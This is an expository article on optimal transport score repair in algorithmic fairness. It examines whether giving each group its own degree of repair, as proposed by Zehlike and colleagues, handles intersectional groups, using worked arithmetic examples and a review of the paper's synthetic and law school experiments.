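# Group-specific degrees of repair in optimal transport fairness, and whether they handle intersecting protected attributes

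## What does it mean to repair scores, and what is an intersectional group?

Score repair is a technique in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably. Banks, colleges, employers and insurers often rank applicants by a score from a statistical model, such as a credit score or a prediction of college grades. When one group's scores tend to be lower than another's, fewer of its members get loans or college places. A repair method leaves the model unchanged and replaces each person's raw score with a repaired score, so that the groups' score distributions move closer together or coincide.

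Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. A single-attribute group consists of people who share one value on one protected attribute, such as all women. An intersectional group consists of people who share one value on each of several protected attributes, such as Black women. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) proposes a repair method that can give each group its own degree of repair, and presents this freedom as a way to account for people who face disadvantage on several grounds at once. The proposal connects statistical work on moving distributions with legal work on combined discrimination.

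### Demographic parity

Repair methods of this kind aim at demographic parity, also known as statistical parity: scores have the same distribution in every group considered. For a score S and a group g, the condition is

P(S ≤ s | group g) = P(S ≤ s), for every score s and every group g.

A decision maker who then accepts everyone above a cutoff accepts the same share of each group, wherever the cutoff lies.

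Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs does not produce this result, because other inputs carry much of the same information. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of body height, which correlates strongly with sex. A model given height but not sex can still score men and women differently. Repair instead explicitly uses each person's group membership to remove the difference.

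Demographic parity ignores whether the scores are accurate, so an analyst can check it with only the scores and the group labels. Other fairness criteria compare error rates, such as the share of reliable borrowers whom a bank wrongly rejects in each group, and checking them requires the true outcomes. Demographic parity is therefore easy to apply, but it leaves open whether equal distributions are the right goal in a given case.

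### Parity on each attribute and parity across intersections

The phrase "every group considered" hides a choice. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population in which race and sex are independent and evenly split, so that Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier accepts Black men and white women, and nobody else. The selection rates are:

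| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies single-attribute parity, which is demographic parity across the groups of each attribute taken alone. But it violates intersectional parity, which is demographic parity across all the intersectional groups, as badly as any classifier could. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by design or by accident. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms frequently satisfy their constraints on single attributes but leave substantial violations for intersectional groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) explains that this happens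 through averaging, because high scores for some members of a group can offset low scores for others.

Exact intersectional parity does guarantee single-attribute parity. The score distribution among all women is an average of the distributions among Black women and white women, weighted by each group's share of all women. If every intersectional group has the same distribution F, that average is also F, whatever the weights. The same holds for men, for Black people and for white people.

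Single-attribute groups overlap. A Black woman, for example, belongs to both the group of Black people and the group of women, but to only one intersectional group. A method that computes a person's new score from their position in their group requires each person to belong to exactly one, so Zehlike and colleagues start from groups defined by every combination of the attributes. With N yes-or-no attributes there are at most 2^N groups, or 4 for two attributes and 32 for five.

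### The legal origin of the idea

The concern with intersections predates the statistical work on them. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) criticised courts for examining discrimination along one axis at a time. Her leading example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), in which five Black women sued General Motors in a Missouri federal district court over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority in a recession. The plaintiffs argued that the system perpetuated the earlier exclusion.

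The court found no sex discrimination that the seniority system could have perpetuated, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. The court said they could sue over race, sex, or either, "but not a combination of both". The judge worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In 1977 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the seniority claim on a different ground, that federal law protects neutral seniority systems.

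In the terms of the table above, the district court considered the margins but declined to consider the cells. Crenshaw also described the reverse problem. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court held that a plaintiff who complained as a Black woman could not represent all women, so she could not use statistics about women in general. She was left with figures on Black women alone, which were so small that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap. The court would not infer discrimination from that.

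Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality covers more than membership in a group defined by several attributes. She argued that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, sometimes as the combined effect of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes specifically as Black women, in a form that is not the sum of the two. A test of intersectional parity can detect any of these forms if it lowers Black women's scores, but cannot identify which one is responsible.

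### Matching people by rank

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. When each person has one score and the cost is the squared change in score, the solution keeps people in the same order. The lowest scorer in the first distribution gets the lowest score in the second, the median scorer gets the median score, and so on.

In a small example, two people have scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the available new scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If they keep their order, each moves by 0.4 and the total cost is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If they swap places, one moves by 0.6 and the other by 0.2, for a total cost of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. In general, for scores x < y and new scores a < b, swapping adds 2(y − x)(b − a) to the cost. This is always positive, so any plan that reverses two people can be improved by putting them back in order.

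A quantile function Q makes this precise. Q(u) is the score at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1, so Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of the group do not exceed. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average movement, here in squared score points, that turns one into the other:

W₂² = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du.

Many authors reserve the name for the square root, W₂, which is in ordinary score points.

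To bring several groups together, a repair method needs a common destination. The barycenter is the distribution ν with the smallest weighted sum of W₂² to the groups' distributions, usually with each group's share of the population as its weight. The integral above treats every rank separately, so the minimisation does too. At each rank u, the task is to find the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the groups' scores at that rank, and that number is their weighted average:

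Q_ν(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + w_G Q_G(u).

The barycenter differs from the pooled distribution of everyone's scores. If two groups' scores form well-separated bell curves, the pooled distribution has two humps, while the barycenter has a single hump between them, nearer to the larger group's.

Repair can also move scores to a distribution other than the barycenter. Dwork and colleagues (2012) earlier moved the disadvantaged group onto the distribution of the privileged one. Zehlike and colleagues prefer the barycenter because it does not impose one group's distribution on the rest and because it changes scores the least. They prove that, among all ways of giving every group the same distribution, moving people by rank to the barycenter produces the smallest average squared change in scores. This average serves as a measure of lost accuracy, on the assumption that the raw scores contain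 information worth keeping.

### Going part of the way

A decision maker may not want to pay the full cost. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, introduced partial repair, in which each group travels only a fraction of the distance. In the notation of Zehlike and colleagues, that fraction is the degree of repair θ, between 0 and 1:

repaired score = (1 − θ) × raw score + θ × barycenter score at the same rank.

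Both terms on the right rise with a person's rank, so repair never reverses the order of two members of the same group. Each person's score moves a fraction θ of the way to the barycenter. The transport cost is measured in squared points, so using the same θ for everyone makes the cost θ² times that of full repair, or a quarter if every score moves halfway.

Feldman and colleagues applied the formula to a model's input data, one numerical feature at a time, while Zehlike and colleagues apply it to the model's output scores. Feldman and colleagues also measured movement by absolute distance instead of squared distance, which makes the best common score at each rank the median of the groups' scores. If three equally weighted groups have scores of 40, 50 and 90 at some rank, the median is 50 and the barycenter score is 60.

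An invented example from the same paper shows that repair changes the spread of scores as well as their average. Women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. Full repair gives both groups a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The score of a man two standard deviations above his group's mean rises from 500 to 625, and the score of a woman at the same rank among women falls from 750 to 625.

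On real data, the loss of utility varied widely. Feldman and colleagues measured utility as one minus the average of the error rates on the two outcome classes, so guessing scores 50%. Full repair by sex lowered utility from about 74% to 72% on US census records used to predict income, while full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50% on German credit records. They also repaired the census data across race and sex jointly, treating white women, non-white men, non-white women and white men as separate groups. This lowered utility about as much as repairing by race alone or by sex alone, whichever loss was larger, which they attributed partly to the size of the data set. Repair across intersectional groups therefore predates the 2017 proposal, which added the option of a different θ for each group.

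### A college with two groups of applicants

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate uniform repair, which uses the same θ for everyone, with a deliberately extreme example. A college admits the top half of its applicants. Groups A and B are the same size, and their raw scores are distributed in the same shape, but A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and B's from 0.5 to 1. The barycenter has the same shape and runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Full repair raises every score in A by 0.25 and lowers every score in B by 0.25.

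The admission rates at θ = 0.5 depend on the shape. The table assumes that scores are spread evenly within each group.

| θ | Repaired scores, A | Repaired scores, B | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.875 | 25% | 75% | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 0.0625 |

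If scores followed a bell curve, which is closer to what Zehlike and colleagues draw, fewer than a quarter of A would get in at θ = 0.5, because fewer of its members would score near the top of its range.

Halfway repair falls well short of the 80 percent rule, the usual American standard for equal treatment, under which the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the other group's. With evenly spread scores, A's admission rate is θ/2 and B's is 1 − θ/2, so the ratio of A's rate to B's is one third at θ = 0.5 and reaches four fifths only at θ of about 0.89.

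Full repair makes the groups equal but can treat similar individuals very differently. The best applicant in A and the weakest in B both have raw scores of about 0.5. Full repair moves the first to 0.75 and the second to 0.25, so the first is admitted comfortably and the second comes last. More generally, the upper half of A displaces the lower half of B, although everyone in that half of B had a higher raw score. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar results. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) connects this principle to the Aristotelian idea of treating like cases alike.

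### The beliefs behind the endpoints

Whether that displacement is an injustice or a correction depends on what the raw scores measure. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguished the construct space, the qualities on which a decision ought to rest, from the observed space, the data available about those qualities. For instance, a college may care about perseverance but see only the answers to a questionnaire about it. They then named two "worldviews" about how the spaces relate.

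Under "what you see is what you get", the observed data accurately represent the underlying qualities. Group differences in the scores are real, so Zehlike and colleagues assign this view to θ = 0. Under "we're all equal", which corresponds to θ = 1, the groups have essentially the same distribution of underlying qualities, and any gap in the scores comes from how people were measured or from other outside influences. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of this view, in which the groups do differ, but for reasons beyond their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, and the decision should treat them as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same for both readings, though only the first is a factual claim.

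Data alone will rarely settle the matter. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from arrest records. If members of one group are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, the records exaggerate that group's reoffending, and so will the model. The true rates typically can't be measured, so the analyst has to make an assumption about them, and a wrong one harms people whichever way it errs. Friedler and colleagues point out that if the groups really do differ, equalising their results discriminates against the group that performs better.

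Believing that "we're all equal" does not determine which common distribution both groups' scores should be moved to. Suppose biased measurement has lowered every score in group A by 0.5 and group B's scores are correct. The true common distribution is then B's, which runs from 0.5 to 1, and not the barycenter. The college would admit the same people under either distribution because it takes the top half. But if scores are evenly spread, a bank that lends to everyone above 0.6 would accept 80% of applicants with B's distribution and 30% with the barycenter.

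The truth may also lie between the two worldviews. Friedler and colleagues mention that groups may differ somewhat in the relevant qualities while biased measurement widens the gap. An intermediate θ suits this case. In the college example, θ = 0.5 reduces the difference between the group averages from 0.5 to 0.25, which fits the belief that half of the observed difference comes from biased measurement. If measurement is more biased against some groups than others, a single θ cannot suit all of them.

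## How does the method give each group its own degree of repair, and what was tested?

If θ can vary from group to group, a decision maker can correct more for groups whose measurements are more biased. Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *A Continuous Framework for Fairness*, proposed this as an option in their repair method, the Continuous Fairness Algorithm. They worked through three examples but reported no experiments. Meike Zehlike joined them for a second version in September 2019, titled *Matching Code and Law*, which added tests on two data sets.

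### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm first sorts people by N yes-or-no traits into at most 2^N intersectional groups and skips any empty ones. An attribute with more than two values needs several traits. For example, sex and a three-way ethnicity can take four traits, one for sex and one for each ethnicity. If each person has exactly one ethnicity, only six of the 16 combinations can contain anyone.

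Next, the algorithm estimates the distribution of raw scores in each group k and the group's share of the population, w_k. The raw scores can come from any source, such as a machine learning model or a panel of interviewers. The method assumes that the decision maker prefers higher scores and that scores are continuous, so that ties are negligible. People in one group with the same raw score have no order among themselves, so if the barycenter spreads their part of the ranking over several scores, only a lottery can decide who gets which score. Zehlike and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the raw scores where many people tie.

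The third step computes the barycenter, the target of the repair, from the groups' raw distributions and population shares. It does not use the degrees of repair, so the target stays the same whatever θ each group receives.

The algorithm then moves each group toward the barycenter by its own degree of repair, θ_k. For a person in group k with raw score s, the formula for partial repair is the same as before, with θ_k in place of θ:

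repaired score = (1 − θ_k) × s + θ_k × Q_ν(F_k(s)).

Here F_k(s) is the person's rank within group k, given as the share of the group who score s or less, and Q_ν gives the barycenter score at that rank. Changing θ_k changes scores only in group k, though it can change anyone's place in the overall ranking.

Finally, the decision maker applies an ordinary rule, such as admitting the top half, to the repaired scores. Zehlike and colleagues propose that an impartial agent, such as a regulator, carry out the repair so that the decision maker never works from the raw scores.

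Zehlike and colleagues define the algorithm for a single θ. They add, in only two sentences and a footnote, that θ may also differ by group and that this may help with intersectionality.

### Why some groups would receive more repair

They justify setting θ separately for each group on the grounds that some groups are especially disadvantaged, for example because their members have several protected characteristics at once. A higher θ brings such a group closer to demographic parity. Only one of their three main examples involves intersecting attributes. In it, a lender scores applicants who are Black or white and male or female, which makes four groups. There is evidence that the raw scores are biased against Black applicants and against men, and that the bias against Black men is greater still. The lender can then choose a higher θ for Black men than for the other three groups.

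The example has no numbers, so suppose the four groups are equal in size, their scores have the same spread, and their average raw scores are those listed below. The barycenter's average is then 650.

| Group | Average raw score | θ = 0.5 for everyone | θ = 0.9 for Black men, 0.5 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 700 | 675 | 675 |
| White men | 660 | 655 | 655 |
| Black women | 660 | 655 | 655 |
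| Black men | 580 | 615 | 643 |

Uniform repair halves the gap between white women and Black men, from 120 points to 60. The extra repair for Black men reduces it to 32. White men and Black women lose 5 points either way, despite the supposed bias against them, because they start above the barycenter.

Zehlike and colleagues write that the higher θ pushes Black men's scores closer to the barycenter than those of the other groups. This depends on where the groups start, because repair leaves each group at a fraction 1 − θ_k of its original distance from the barycenter. In the table, Black men end 7 points from the barycenter, while white men and Black women end 5 points away. Black men would need a θ of about 0.93 to end 5 points away too.

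Zehlike and colleagues take the pattern of bias in the example from outside lending, citing a 1995 study by Ayres and Siegelman of the offers that car dealers made to Black and white men and women. They note that in other settings women may be the ones who face discrimination. They do not estimate how biased credit scores are against each of the four groups, or give a rule for turning such an estimate into a value of θ.

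They also mention another use for unequal degrees of repair, when a disadvantaged group contains one subgroup with low scores and another that outscores the advantaged group. Repairing both subgroups fully would lower the high scorers' scores. The decision maker could instead split the group, giving the high-scoring subgroup a low θ so that it keeps most of its lead and the low-scoring subgroup a high θ. The degrees of repair would then differ because of the subgroups' positions relative to the barycenter, not because one subgroup's scores are more biased.

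### What the optimality theorem proves

Zehlike and colleagues set out four requirements for repaired scores. Similar people should receive similar scores, the scores should carry no information about group membership, a person who scored higher than another before repair should not score lower afterward, and the decision maker should lose as little information as possible. If the groups' raw score distributions differ, the first three can all hold across the whole population only if everyone receives the same score, which would make the scores useless. Zehlike and colleagues therefore require similarity and preserved order only within groups.

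For similarity, they define an individual fairness error. It compares pairs of people in the same group and measures how much repair changes the gap between their scores:

E_ind = Σ_k w_k × average over pairs (x, y) in group k of ½ × (change in x's score − change in y's score)².

Half the average squared difference between two random draws is the variance, so E_ind is the average variance of the score changes within groups. This ties it closely to the cost of repair:

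cost of repair = E_ind + Σ_k w_k × (average change in group k)².

The theorem concerns full repair, θ = 1 for every group. It includes the previous section's result that moving people by rank to the barycenter gives every group the same distribution at the lowest transport cost. It adds that this also minimises the individual fairness error, E_ind, and, when each person has a single score, preserves the order within groups. Shifting a whole group up or down by a constant does not change E_ind, so the proof centres every distribution at zero. The second term above then vanishes and E_ind equals the transport cost, which the barycenter is already known to minimise.

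E_ind includes only pairs within a group, so it doesn't measure the conflict between groups that makes full repair controversial. In the college example, full repair shifts each group as a whole, so E_ind is zero even though the best applicant in A and the weakest in B end up far apart.

The theorem covers only repairs that move every group to a common distribution, so it does not apply to partial repair, whether uniform or group-specific. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) states the result with the same restriction. If the degrees of repair differ, at least one group is not moved all the way to the barycenter, and the groups generally do not end up with a common distribution. Hacker and colleagues nonetheless write that optimal transport maximises the decision maker's utility under varying fairness constraints, a broader claim than the theorem's.

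A weaker guarantee holds for any choice of θ_k. Each group reaches its own partly repaired distribution with the least possible movement. But the theorem gives no reason to think those distributions are the best targets. Some other set might leave the groups just as close together with less movement.

### The test on synthetic data

For their first experiment, Zehlike and colleagues generated raw scores for 100,000 imaginary people of two sexes and three ethnicities, who form six intersectional groups of equal size. The scores are whole numbers from 3 to 88 and roughly follow a bell curve in each group, with means and spreads that differ between groups. Groups 3, 5 and 6 are disadvantaged, Group 3 the least and Group 6 the most. If the numbering continues as it begins, Groups 3 and 6 are the two sexes of one ethnicity, while Group 5 is one sex of another ethnicity whose other sex is not disadvantaged.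 The disadvantage would then be intersectional, because neither sex nor ethnicity alone would fully reveal it.

The paper uses two measures of how much repair disturbs the ranking. Precision at k is the share of the top k people after repair who were also in the top k before. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the value of the people in the top k, giving less weight to lower positions, and compares the total with that of the raw ranking. Both measures treat the raw ranking as perfectly correct. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and uses it to estimate the largest loss of ranking quality that repair could cause.

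They measured fairness with what they call the disparity measure, which is a group's share of the people selected divided by its share of the population. They treat 0.8 as the threshold, by analogy with the 80 percent rule. Their test is more lenient than that rule because it compares a group with the average instead of with the most successful group. If two groups are the same size and one has a disparity measure of 0.8, the other has 1.2, so the first group's selection rate is only two thirds of the second's.

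The table gives the largest NDCG loss at each θ, and the rank at which each disadvantaged group reaches a disparity measure of 0.8.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of NDCG | near 0 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Group 3 reaches 0.8 | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Group 5 reaches 0.8 | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Group 6 reaches 0.8 | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

The losses in NDCG look small partly because it penalizes swaps between people with similar scores only lightly. If someone with a raw score of 60 takes the place of someone with 66, that place loses only about 9% of its value. Precision at k counts the same swap as a complete miss, and it fell substantially at both θ = 0.5 and θ = 1. Zehlike and colleagues treat precision as an approximate measure of their individual fairness error, but in the college example E_ind is zero at full repair while precision among the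 top half is 50%, because members of A take half the places that members of B held.

The run at θ = 0 should leave every score unchanged, so it serves as a check on the program. Precision should be 1 at every cutoff, but it fell to 0.751 at around rank 2,000, so about a quarter of the top 2,000 changed. NDCG stayed close to 1, which suggests the people who changed places had nearly equal scores. The authors say the program works poorly on groups that are small or whose scores vary too little within some interval, and they advise using the raw scores when θ is 0. Ties may also have contributed, because 100,000 people share at most 86 different scores.

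The result for Group 6 at θ = 1 is harder to dismiss. Full repair should give all six groups the same distribution, so each should hold about a sixth of the places at every cutoff. In a random selection of 1,000 people, a group would hold about 167 places, and chance would leave it with fewer than the 133 needed for a measure of 0.8 less than 1% of the time. Yet Group 6 does not reach 0.8 until rank 91,000. A cutoff there would exclude only 9,000 people, about half of them from Group 6.

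Even if Group 6 filled all the lowest positions, it would reach 0.8 at about rank 96,200. In the raw ranking it does so at 95,000, close to the worst possible case, and full repair brings that point forward by only 4,000 ranks. These crossing points are a crude summary, because a group can gain many places higher up while its measure stays below 0.8. The paper reports that many more members of the disadvantaged groups appear in the upper ranks as θ rises. But if full repair had worked as the theory predicts, Group 6 would have crossed the threshold almost at once.

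Zehlike and colleagues attribute the imprecision to approximating continuous mathematics in a computer program. They conclude that the method suits large groups and decisions that select many people, but not decisions that accept only the first 10 to 100. Their explanation does not fully account for the result for Group 6, which has more than 16,000 members and falls short through the first 90,000 ranks. Too little variation in the group's scores may be a cause, but Zehlike and colleagues did not test this.

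All three runs applied a single θ to all six groups. The program requires a separate θ for each group, but the sample commands for these data on its PyPI page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages) also use the same value for all six, either 0 or 1. Testing group-specific repair would only have required entering different values, such as 1 for Group 6 and 0.5 for the rest. The results at θ = 1 suggest that this might not have helped Group 6 much, because the program was least successful at bringing that group to parity, even though it has the strongest claim to extra repair.

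### The test on law school data

The second experiment used records of 21,792 American law students. About 84% were white, fewer than 6% were Black, and slightly under 44% were women. The raw score was the student's Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score, which ranges from 11 to 48 in these data. Zehlike and colleagues ran the algorithm only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

At θ = 0, Black students reached a disparity measure of 0.8 only at rank 21,300, when fewer than 500 students remained. For a class of 500, the measure was below 0.2, which means at most about six Black students, compared with nearly 30 if the class matched their share of the population. At θ = 1, the measure for the same class size was around 1.

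The improvement was large but uneven. With full repair, Black students reached 0.8 at rank 100, fell below it, and then were above it only at ranks 400 to 600, 1,200 to 6,500, and from 7,600 on. A cutoff at rank 500 would pass the test, but one at rank 1,000 would fail.

Full repair lowered NDCG by at most 1.2%, much less than in the synthetic data. Part of the reason is probably that white students have 84% of the weight in the barycenter, so it lies close to their own distribution and their scores hardly move. The program again disturbed the ranking at θ = 0, where precision fell to 0.717 at rank 600. Runs in both experiments took between 6.5 and 12.3 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

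The law school records also contain each student's average grade at the end of the first year. Comparing the scores with these grades could have shown whether the repaired scores predicted performance less accurately than the raw scores. The experiment instead treats the raw LSAT ranking as the ideal, so it measures how far repair changes the ranking but not how much it reduces accuracy.

Zehlike and colleagues did not test intersectional groups. They explain that their fairness measures differed little between men and women, so they concentrated on Black students. The code page likewise has separate runs for sex (two groups) and race (eight groups). But similar results for men and women overall do not imply similar results for men and women within each racial group, as the example of fairness gerrymandering showed.

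Combining the attributes would have produced some very small groups. American Indian students make up around 0.5% of the data, or about 110 people, and perhaps 50 of them are women. Hacker and colleagues later wrote that the method needs groups of at least several hundred people to work well. Black women would probably have been a large enough group, since there were more than 500 of them if women are as common among Black students as in the data as a whole.

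### Later work by the same researchers

The 2020 framework paper by Hacker and colleagues repeats the claim about intersectionality more firmly. It states that different values of θ can boost particularly disadvantaged groups, and that this allows the model to handle intersectional discrimination. It cites the two experiments above as evidence that the model works and adds no new ones.

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, extended the approach to fairness criteria that depend on true outcomes. Their Fair Interpolation Method (FAIM) does not aim at demographic parity. It seeks a compromise between three other criteria for a score that predicts whether a person is "positive", for example whether they will repay a loan:

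- Calibration within groups: the average score in each group equals the share of its members who are positive.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in every group.

In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that the three criteria are generally incompatible, and *Beyond Incompatibility* contains a short version of the argument. Let group t have N_t members, of whom n_t are positive. If both kinds of balance hold, negatives have some average score x and positives some average score y in every group. Calibration then requires

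x(N_t − n_t) + y·n_t = n_t

for each group. With two groups, this gives two linear equations in two unknowns. One solution is always x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. There is no other solution unless the two groups have the same share of positives. An imperfect score therefore has to violate at least one criterion whenever those shares differ.

FAIM computes three score distributions for each group, each of which fully satisfies one fairness criterion. For calibration, it replaces each score with the share of people in that group with that score who turned out positive. For balance in the negative class, it moves the groups' score distributions for negatives to their barycenter, and it does the same with the positives for balance in the positive class. For each group, the decision maker assigns the three distributions weights that add up to 1, and FAIM moves the group's scores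 to the barycenter of the three under those weights.

These weights are also called θ, but they express the relative importance of the criteria, not a degree of repair. Each group can have its own set of weights, so FAIM offers the same freedom as the earlier algorithm. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues mention this but, "for simplicity of presentation", give every group the same weights in all their experiments. They still do so in the version they revised after the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

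None of the experiments involved intersectional groups. In the first, a synthetic lender scored 100,000 applicants, overrating an advantaged group and underrating a disadvantaged one. Without FAIM, it rejected 99% of the creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged group. With equal weights on the three criteria, FAIM reduced this to 45%. In the advantaged group, the share of uncreditworthy applicants accepted fell from 87% to 56%. Overall accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.3%.

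The second experiment used COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The researchers analysed records from Broward County, Florida, separately by sex, race and age. FAIM moved few people across the line between low and high risk. The original scores were so inaccurate in the middle of the range that the researchers recommended abandoning the model instead of repairing it.

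The third experiment grouped 62,461 items of women's clothing from the online retailer Zalando by whether customers saw their brands often or rarely. FAIM gave relevant items from the less visible brands better positions, but this result has little bearing on people who belong to several protected groups.

### Other work on partial repair

Other researchers have developed repair toward the barycenter without taking up the group-specific option. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), by del Barrio and colleagues, cites the original proposal and covers both full and partial repair, but only for two groups. Its version of partial repair randomly selects which people's data to repair fully and leaves the rest unchanged, rather than moving everyone's data part of the way.

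*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) partially repairs people's scores, using one parameter λ for both groups. This shrinks the average gap between the groups' scores at the same rank to exactly 1 − λ of its original size. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) fully repairs two groups. It justifies using the barycenter by showing that the error of the best possible classifier rises by at most a constant times a measure of how far apart the groups' distributions were.

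These methods compare two groups at a time, so they do not address a population divided by several attributes at once. Neither the original researchers' papers nor these three later works test unequal degrees of repair on intersectional groups. Such a test may exist elsewhere, since these methods are only a small part of the literature on optimal transport and fairness.

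## What happens to the groups when their degrees of repair differ?

Many of the effects of unequal degrees of repair on groups follow from simple arithmetic on the repair formula, without experiments. Zehlike and colleagues point out only a few of them.

### Distances, gaps and the centre

Let d_k(u) be the distance between group k's raw score at rank u and the barycenter's score at that rank, Q_k(u) − Q_ν(u). It is positive if the group is above the barycenter and negative if it is below. Repair leaves a fraction 1 − θ_k of this distance, so the gap that remains between two groups j and k at the same rank is

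(1 − θ_j) d_j(u) − (1 − θ_k) d_k(u).

If both groups have the same θ, the gap after repair is 1 − θ times the original gap. Uniform repair therefore shrinks all gaps between groups in the same proportion and never changes the groups' order. With unequal degrees of repair, a gap can shrink, grow or change sign.

Exact intersectional parity requires θ_k = 1 for every group that does not already match the barycenter, so group-specific degrees matter only to a decision maker who accepts less than parity. Parity means that (1 − θ_k) d_k(u) is the same for every group at every rank. The barycenter score is the weighted average of the groups' scores, so the distances d_k(u) have a weighted average of zero. Some groups must then be above the barycenter and others below it, unless they all match it. Since θ_k is at most 1, repair cannot move a group past the barycenter, so the groups can meet only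 there.

Unequal repair also moves the centre of the scores. The average repaired score at rank u, across all groups, is

Q_ν(u) − Σ_k w_k θ_k d_k(u).

With a uniform θ, the sum is zero and the average does not change. If low-scoring groups receive more repair than high-scoring ones, the average rises. The barycenter of the repaired distributions equals this new average, so it no longer matches the target the algorithm used.

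### An example with four groups

Suppose four groups of equal size have score distributions that differ only in their means, which are 62, 58, 50 and 38. Their barycenter has the same shape and a mean of 52. In the table, the race gap is the average score of white people minus that of Black people, and the sex gap is the average score of women minus that of men.

| Degrees of repair | White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Race gap | Sex gap |
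|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 62 | 58 | 50 | 38 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 57 | 55 | 51 | 45 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 for Black men, 0 for the rest | 62 | 58 | 50 | 50.6 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 for Black women, 0 for the rest | 62 | 58 | 52 | 38 | 15 | 9 |

Uniform repair at 0.5 halves both gaps. Repairing only Black men's scores, with θ = 0.9, reduces the sex gap much further but the race gap slightly less, at nearly twice the cost of repair. It also raises the overall average from 52 to 55.15, so Black women, whose scores have not changed, go from 2 points below the average to more than 5 points below it.

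Black men have also overtaken Black women, by 0.6 points. If Black women receive no repair, this happens whenever θ for Black men exceeds about 0.86, because Black men start 14 points below the barycenter and Black women only 2. If Black women have θ = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.93. One group can overtake another only if both are on the same side of the barycenter, so Black men can never overtake white men in this example. With only two groups, the barycenter lies between them at every rank, so decision makers who have used group-specific repair only for men and women, or only for two racial groups, will not have seen overtaking.

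Overtaking can be correct. Setting θ = 0.9 for Black men alone fits the belief that biased measurement has lowered their scores by 12.6 points and has not affected Black women's scores. If so, Black men would score slightly higher than Black women without the bias. But evidence that Black men face more bias than Black women does not by itself support such a large correction.

### The limits of a group's own θ

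Full repair raises Black women's average by only 2 points, because it is already close to the barycenter. Suppose the decision maker has good evidence that biased measurement has lowered Black women's scores by 5 points. Correcting this would take θ = 2.5, which the method does not allow. If only the ranking matters, lowering both white groups' scores by 5 points would correct Black women's position relative to them. But Black men's scores would also have to fall by 5 points, and repair can only raise them.

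The problem is worse for a group above the barycenter. If biased measurement has lowered white women's scores by 4 points, their average should be 66 instead of 62, but any positive θ lowers it further. A group's θ can correct for bias only if the bias has pushed the group away from the barycenter, and it can't move the group past the barycenter.

A high θ also weakens the link between a group's own results and its repaired scores. Zehlike and colleagues write that if a disadvantaged group scores particularly well one year, it will end up closer to the advantaged group and win more places. Suppose Black men's average raw score rises by 10 points, from 38 to 48. Since they are a quarter of the population, the barycenter rises by 2.5 points. With θ = 0.9, their average repaired score rises by 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 points, about a third of the raw improvement. With full repair for everyone,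 all four groups rise by 2.5 points and Black men win no extra places.

### Gaps that move the wrong way

Fully repairing only Black women's scores raises their average. This narrows the race gap, because Black people score lower on average than white people, but widens the sex gap from 8 to 9, because women already score higher on average than men. Fully repairing only white men's scores lowers their average from 58 to 52, which narrows the race gap from 16 to 13 but widens the sex gap from 8 to 11. Repairing a single group narrows both gaps only if that group is white women, who belong to the higher-scoring group on both attributes, or Black men, who belong to the lower-scoring group on both.

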